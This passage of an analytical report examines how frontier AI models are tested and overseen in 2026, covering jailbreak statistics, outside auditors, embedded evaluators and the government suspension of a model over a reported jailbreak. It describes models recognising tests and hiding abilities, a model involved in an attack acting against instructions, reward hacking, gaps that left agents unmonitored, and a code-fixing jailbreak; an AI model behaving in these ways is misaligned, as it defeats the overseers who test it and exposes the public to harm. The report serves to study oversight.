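Attempts are also rarely independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 25 variations on each of 12 basic questions, a model that refuses one variation of a question will probably refuse the others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between variations, Kaur's correction reduces the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

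A rate of 1% is realistic for today's safeguards under attack. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### Attackers do not choose at random

The calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, who run into a model's faults by accident. But a determined attacker learns from each refusal, tries variations on what nearly worked, and copies methods others have shared. Even an attacker who did none of this, but made 300 independent attempts against a model that fails 1% of the time, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

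Suppose a model's safeguards fail only on a kind of request that makes up one in a million requests. A test of 300 random requests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can succeed every time and tell others, so the safeguards might fail for nearly all attackers even though the test found no failures. The 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to requests sampled the way the test sampled them, not to requests that attackers choose.

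Expert red-teaming imitates an attacker better because the experts also search for the weak point. But their attempts can't go into the same calculation. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they all follow a single line of attack. To know what the expert's failure proves, one also has to know how often the same team finds a fault when there is one. Developers could measure this by giving the team a model known to have the fault. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how the testers did.

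Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. More attempts don't help then, because even 300,000 refusals would show only how the model behaves when tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a test of behaviour can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, so any safety argument based only on such tests assumes that it does. This problem weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones, since a model that has actually done something dangerous is able to do it. Examining a model's internal workings might eventually provide the missing evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current techniques for explaining what models do as unreliable.

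### Danger before release

Even a perfect test can come too late. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because most of the danger begins when customers get them. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI can cause harm earlier. By the time a company tests a model just before release, someone may already have stolen it, employees may have misused it in secret, or the model may have acted against its instructions while staff were using it.

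The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supported METR's view. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so a law requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. Outsiders may not know that such models exist, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

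METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before many of their staff start using a model, and try to forecast those capabilities before training it. This would give earlier warning, but the warning would help only if somebody acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided to let the test continue.

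### Why imperfect tests still help

Tests can't prove that an AI model is safe, but they can be useful in the same way that imperfect measurements are useful to engineers. Engineers estimate how wrong a measurement might be, leave a margin at least that large, and measure again later.

Suppose a regulator wants to act before any model can complete 40-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. AISI's low-budget estimate is two hours, which would put the best models more than four doublings away, or about 20 months at 4.7 months per doubling. The high-budget estimate of 14 hours leaves only about seven months, or less if progress is faster. A regulator who had seen only the low-budget estimate would overestimate the time left and might act too late. But if it knew that the low-budget test understated the length about sevenfold, it could set its threshold on that test at just under six hours instead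 of 40.

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so a sevenfold margin could soon be too small, and the regulator would have to repeat the expensive test regularly. Like a threshold, the margin should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

The margin should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of attempts and an acceptable model fails in 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 attempts without a failure before approving the model. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs about 92,000.

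A generous margin will hold back some harmless models, and margins don't work for every test. When the plausible range runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, no sensible margin is wide enough. A margin based on a model's behaviour also offers little protection if the model was hiding what it could do. The reply is therefore persuasive for abilities that testers can measure fairly well and that improve gradually, such as hacking, but much less so for rare failures and concealed abilities.

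Testers are making some progress on measurement. AISI now runs tests at several computing limits and is trying to find the lowest one that gives an informative result. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Results that should change minds

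A model's failure at a dangerous task would be stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if its score had stopped rising well before the testers ran out of computing power. The evidence would be stronger still if a second team, using different methods and unaware of the first team's result, also couldn't get the model to do the task, and if both teams had reliably found the same ability in a model known to have it. After release, confidence in the tests should grow if the failures people report are about as common and as serious as the tests predicted.

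If a model fails a test in April but succeeds in May with a new tool, that should quickly reduce confidence in other recent failures on similar tests. Confidence should also fall if ordinary users take only days to find a serious flaw that weeks of testing missed.

Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make these judgements. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of attempts. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test questions had produced a response from its early model Claude 2 that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had collected five responses to each question, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out how often a user who asked one of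 those four questions would get a harmful answer.

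## Can outside testers be independent and well informed?

Developers often have the missing numbers in their own records, but only they can give outsiders access. A tester who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. One who accepts nothing from the company is more independent but may see too little to learn much. Several new arrangements in 2026 tried to address this conflict.

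### From public use to internal records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have.

Someone who tests a model as an ordinary customer learns how the product behaves, but its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. This tester also finds dangers only after the product is on sale.

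With black-box access, testers can use the model before release but cannot look inside it. They may get a version with fewer safeguards and see the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing. Grey-box access lets them train the model further on their own data and see how likely it was to choose each word, so they need fewer attempts for a reliable estimate. With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal workings, and may find abilities that never show in its answers.

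The paper combines these kinds of access with different amounts of information to define three levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product | How the product treats its customers |
| Access Level 1 | Black-box access, an outline of the training data, and the company's word about its own test results | Obvious dangers and basic failures of safeguards |
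| Access Level 2 | Grey-box access and a detailed description of the company's test methods | The model's abilities and safeguards, with more confidence |
| Access Level 3 | White-box access and the company's full test reports and transcripts | Hidden abilities, and whether the company reported its own tests accurately |

Access to a company's internal information can matter to outside testers as much as access to its model. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR had to take this on trust. Anthropic gave METR more information for the review described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*: five passages removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

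Time is often the tightest limit on outside testers, who can make little use of full records without time to read them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, and testers who work for a competitor could bring it what they learned. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers. They describe Access Level 2 as "clearly within reach". When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

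### Working inside the company

Even testers with complete access to a model cannot tell from it whether the company's staff would notice if the model misbehaved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR had before it, that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, and that outsiders need to work inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it now does embedded work for OpenAI, but the first trial of embedded testing supports the argument.

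*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR said one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

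Working on site does not guarantee testers this kind of access. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. OpenAI did extend the visit from two days to six so the investigators could address gaps in their early drafts.

### How much an audit can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in a tester's conclusion. They differ from access levels, which describe what the tester gets.

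| Level | Duration | A claim it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; planned concealment | $1 million or more |
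| AAL-3 | Years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company is obeying an agreed limit, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest difference is between the second level and the third. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they depend on the company not deliberately deceiving the auditor. Suppose a company secretly trains a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-2 auditor could examine the first model thoroughly, report truthfully that the company had followed its rules, and never learn that the second existed. An AAL-3 auditor would also check how the company had used its computing power, and would have a good chance of noticing a large undisclosed training run.

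Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, which means no audit can yet reassure someone who believes a developer would lie. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all carry out such assessments and would gain work from the proposal. But to their credit, they say plainly what current audits cannot detect.

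### Who controls the work

The main American arrangements differ most in how much control the developer keeps.

| | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | The government | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
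| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

All three depend on the developer's continued consent because no US federal law requires a company to give testers access, though Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Sexton's complaint that a developer can withdraw from government testing at any time also applies to the embedded teams.

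CAISI is the outside tester most independent of the companies, since it has public money and its own staff. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across government can take part. But CAISI is not independent of the government, which also wants American AI companies to do well. The purposes NIST gives for the agreements do not include informing the public. If CAISI finds a serious flaw and tells only the developer and other officials, customers cannot take it into account.

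Of the private agreements, Anthropic's with METR has the most generous terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have "employee-like access" and would publish their risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

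The new terms differ substantially from Anthropic's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't know whether the reviewers would have written more bluntly if Anthropic had had no veto. The new terms remove that doubt for METR's future reports, but readers still can't know whether Anthropic would renew a harsh critic's access.

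OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score).

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to that fuller access. The criticism is fair, because assessors confined to an agreed topic may be unable to follow a problem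 into other parts of the company, though they can still do good work on the topic itself.

OpenAI's right to ask assessors to delay publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors give it time to fix a flaw before they publish it, as is normal in software security. But the delay needs a fixed limit, because a company that can keep extending it can in practice block publication.

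Some developers have already accepted stricter limits on their control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for an earlier report on their internal use of AI, and METR did not need their approval to publish the report. But METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they also let it suppress the reports the public most needs.

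### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks for:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
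- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer is a sensible addition because it gives an auditor someone to go to if managers ignore a finding. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

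The accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. But the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day, even if the audit never produced a useful result. Meeting the deadline will show that a company is willing to hire an auditor, but the terms of the contract will be much better evidence of how serious it is.

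### When the tested company pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and its history gives good reason to worry. In 2000, the year before its fraud came to light, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other services. A strict audit would have put both fees at risk. American law now restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and a separate board inspects the auditors, but the companies still pay them.

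An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the worry more directly. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the rules for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors reported much more honestly after the change, and the factories then polluted less.

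This is strong evidence that the way a company hires its auditor can corrupt the results. But the economists changed several rules at once, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a pollution reading, but two good teams may honestly disagree about an AI model. That probably makes the problem worse in AI testing, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false number.

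Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but that this alone is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and would bar companies from paying their own auditors at AAL-3. They also recommend public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors.

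Auditors that specialize in frontier AI may have too few potential clients to satisfy a common safeguard for independence. Some auditing rules treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were the six signatories of the accord, all paying equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its income from each.

Independence also involves more than money. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic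 can revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges is right about authority. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as a precedent, work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only report what it finds. METR's work is still useful. It has found faults in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed, and helped correct the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Friendly outsiders can find a great deal when the company wants to know the answer. METR's record does not yet show what happens in the harder case, when the company would rather keep a finding quiet.

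The Gujarat experiment suggests having developers pay into a common fund. A public body could use the fund to assign and pay testers, and to pay a second team to repeat some of their work. Developers would no longer choose their testers, but testers would still need the developer's cooperation to get access, so the scheme would work much better if they had a legal right to it.

### Too few testers

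Assigning testers at random would achieve little if only a handful were qualified. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If all six companies in the accord took in a team as large as the one at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators in total. That is a small number, but few people have the skills, and AI developers want to hire them too.

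Safeguards for independence make the shortage worse. Moving evaluators between companies stops them from becoming too friendly with their hosts, but they have to learn complicated new systems after each move. A long waiting period before evaluators can join a developer might put off good candidates. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a frontier company work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit.

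Even a team of six can be useful for monitoring a large company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. But those inspectors have legal authority and the support of a whole agency, and a reactor changes far less from month to month than an AI company's models.

The government is also short of capacity. CAISI's yearly budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million, would pay for 25 to 50 AAL-1 audits or at most 15 AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' very rough prices, if CAISI did nothing else. The $100 million that Sexton proposes would pay for up to 100 AAL-2 audits, more than enough for the leading companies, but recruiting the auditors would take longer than approving the money.

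### Signs that a tester is independent

The best sign that testers can be candid without losing access would be a tester who publishes findings that embarrass a developer or lose it money, and who still has full access a year later. One such case could be luck, but several at different companies would be good evidence. If companies repeatedly replaced their harshest assessors, that would suggest that candor puts testers' access at risk, regardless of the contract terms.

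Testers could also publish a list of the access they asked for, what the company refused and the reasons it gave. If the published report has redactions, someone outside the company could read both versions and say whether the missing passages change the conclusion. A government office could do this without revealing secrets.

Repeating some of the tests, as in Gujarat, would provide the strongest evidence. A publicly funded team would retest a random sample of models with the same access and time as the company's chosen assessor. Honest mistakes would cause some disagreements, but if the two teams were equally skilled, each should be the more lenient about half the time. If they disagreed ten times, there would be only about a 1% chance that honest mistakes alone would make the company's assessor the more lenient in nine or more.

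## Do test results change what is released?

A test result is more credible when two teams reach it independently, but it affects the public only if somebody acts on it. Acting on it requires a threshold, someone with the authority to act, and a choice of responses: releasing the model as planned, adding safeguards, limiting access to chosen users, delaying the launch or refusing it.

Test results are rarely clear enough to justify withholding a valuable product, so measures short of that matter a great deal. Adding a filter or releasing first to a small group of users is much less drastic, so weaker evidence can justify it. When developers' own tests have visibly changed a release, the developers have usually taken one of these two measures.

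### The limited release of Mythos

Early signs from training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to its system card (a report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time the company had done so. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. In April, Anthropic therefore released it only to partners who would use it defensively.

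Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 2 June, and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations. If software makers repaired even a fraction of those flaws before criminals had a similar model, the restriction did some good.

However, no threshold required this decision. According to a footnote in the system card, it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and the company's formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low. The tests changed the release because Anthropic's leaders chose to act on the results. Other leaders could have sold the model to everyone despite the same results without breaking any published commitment.

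The restriction was also short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its underlying model was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but filters sent risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got the same model without those filters, under the name Mythos 5. Defenders had a head start of about two months, roughly what Sexton's proposal for staged releases is meant to give them.

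### When tests cannot rule out danger

Developers have been more consistent in how they handle biological risks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it said it had no definitive evidence of such a danger.

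Mythos Preview went through a similar process. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. The company found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had reached this threshold, so it applied strong filters.

When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it is sensible to treat the model as if it had that ability. But this rule is easy to follow because the developer can add a safeguard and still launch the model. For example, a filter might annoy customers by blocking some harmless biology questions, but it would not stop the release.

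Anthropic's higher threshold is a harder test of the rule. A model reaches it if it could significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that the model had not reached this threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true if that help does not extend to creating new weapons on that scale, but no public test directly measures whether it does.

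Judgement is likely to matter more as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends and on the opinions of staff who used the model. At the lower threshold, doubt was enough to trigger safeguards. If the same were true at the higher threshold, where the right response might be not to release the model, someone would have to decide how much doubt justifies withholding it.

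### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The second was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

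Under the order, government access can last up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports have often described it. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 March could share it with power companies on 31 March and with the public some weeks later.

The relevant section of the order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it created.

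The order contains a threshold and names an official to apply it, but the only response it describes is early access for defenders. It does not specify when a result should delay or stop a public release. Its benchmarks also cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and well before the framework existed, the government forced a frontier model off the market.

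| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a jailbreak |
| 12 June, morning | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Customers lose access |
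| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Most details of the first four days come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials that Thursday night and Friday morning.

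The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access.

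Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

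Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account that is slightly less favourable to the company. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government had overreacted to it.

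Officials mainly objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there had been a "lack of seriousness", and that if the company had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. That complaint is weak, because the order was voluntary and the process it promised did not exist yet. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had not objected.

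Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's on-record defence to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said CAISI was responsible for such assessments, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, while AISI's quickest level of testing takes a few days. CAISI may already have done relevant work, since it had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but the government has not published an assessment that would support the order.

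A third explanation, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, is the fear that China could obtain or copy Mythos. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had already revoked its access. Fear of Chinese access would explain why the order targeted foreigners, which makes little sense as a remedy for a jailbreak that Americans could use just as easily.

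### Acting on a flaw without a threshold

Officials and Anthropic disagreed more about which facts mattered than about the facts themselves. Officials cared that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic cared whether the jailbreak gave anyone help they could not get elsewhere, and its tests suggested it did not. Either could have served as a standard if both sides had agreed on it in advance, but the first would be very strict, because AISI reported in 2025 that it could break the safeguards of every system it tested.

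Without a standard, Anthropic also couldn't tell what would end the suspension. It said the order gave no details of the government's concern. Officials variously mentioned the jailbreak, which a company can fix in two weeks, as well as Anthropic's attitude, Chinese access and the need to strengthen the government's own computer systems first, which a company can't do.

The order was a poor match for the reported fault. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted defenders. Those defenders and allied governments lost a tool for finding flaws in important software. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay in Just Security, predicts that the allied governments' loss of access will make other countries doubt whether they can rely on American AI.

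Officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had a new report about one of the most capable hacking models ever released, and they could not know on the first evening how far the technique would go. They could reverse a suspension but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. It would have been easy to defend a short pause while CAISI checked the report, but not an open-ended order with no stated test for lifting it. The emergency powers in the bills before Congress would at least have time limits.

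Anthropic improved the safeguard by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. CAISI has not published its findings, so only Anthropic's summary is available.

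With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could learn the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score very low on the first point and low on the second. It might score high on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The scale would have given both sides common terms in June, but it would not have settled the dispute, because it doesn't specify the score at which a government should act. The first point, like Meta's promise on stopping development, is also relative to other models, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those models improve.

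### How far companies now need approval

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded from the Fable 5 case that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model". No law requires this permission, and the executive order says it is not required. But several other decisions support at least part of the claim.

According to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House had already ordered Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, and when Anthropic did widen access in June, it stressed that it had worked closely with the government. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman said this was "at the request of the US government" and that the company had planned an open launch (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Early in July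 the press reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026)).

Officials can also still enforce their wishes. When the Commerce Department withdrew the June order, it reserved the right to reimpose it if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that those commitments include working with the government on how to release future models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

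The legal basis for those tools is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export rules cover access to a model, since a customer who queries a model doesn't receive the model itself. But the threat of using them works even if the law is weak, because a court case could easily outlast the product.

Transformer's conclusion applies to some models more than others. In June an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that other existing models were below that level. An American company would now take a serious risk by launching a model that strong against the government's wishes. There is little public sign that companies need approval for weaker models, and Washington cannot require a Chinese developer to get approval before publishing a model for anyone to download.

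Approval may not protect a company for long. If Anthropic's account is right, the government agreed to its release of Fable 5, and it lost the product three days later. A formal licence would normally set out the conditions under which it could be withdrawn, so a developer could plan around them.

### The August framework

The White House framework for testing AI models should have made this clearer, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House said the framework was complete by the deadline at the start of August, and officials went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

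Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the 132 pages the government released in September revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September.

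CAISI can't fill the gap because officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That could speed up decisions by bringing the testers closer to the people who decide on releases, but it also makes it easier for those people to influence the findings.

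Some of the secrecy is justified. If the test questions leaked, developers could train models on them, and a list of what a model can attack would help criminals. But the government could publish the rules without revealing the questions or helping hackers. It could state what happens when a model crosses the threshold, who decides, how long a restriction lasts and how a company can appeal.

### The European Union

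The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice published in 2025 describes one accepted way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

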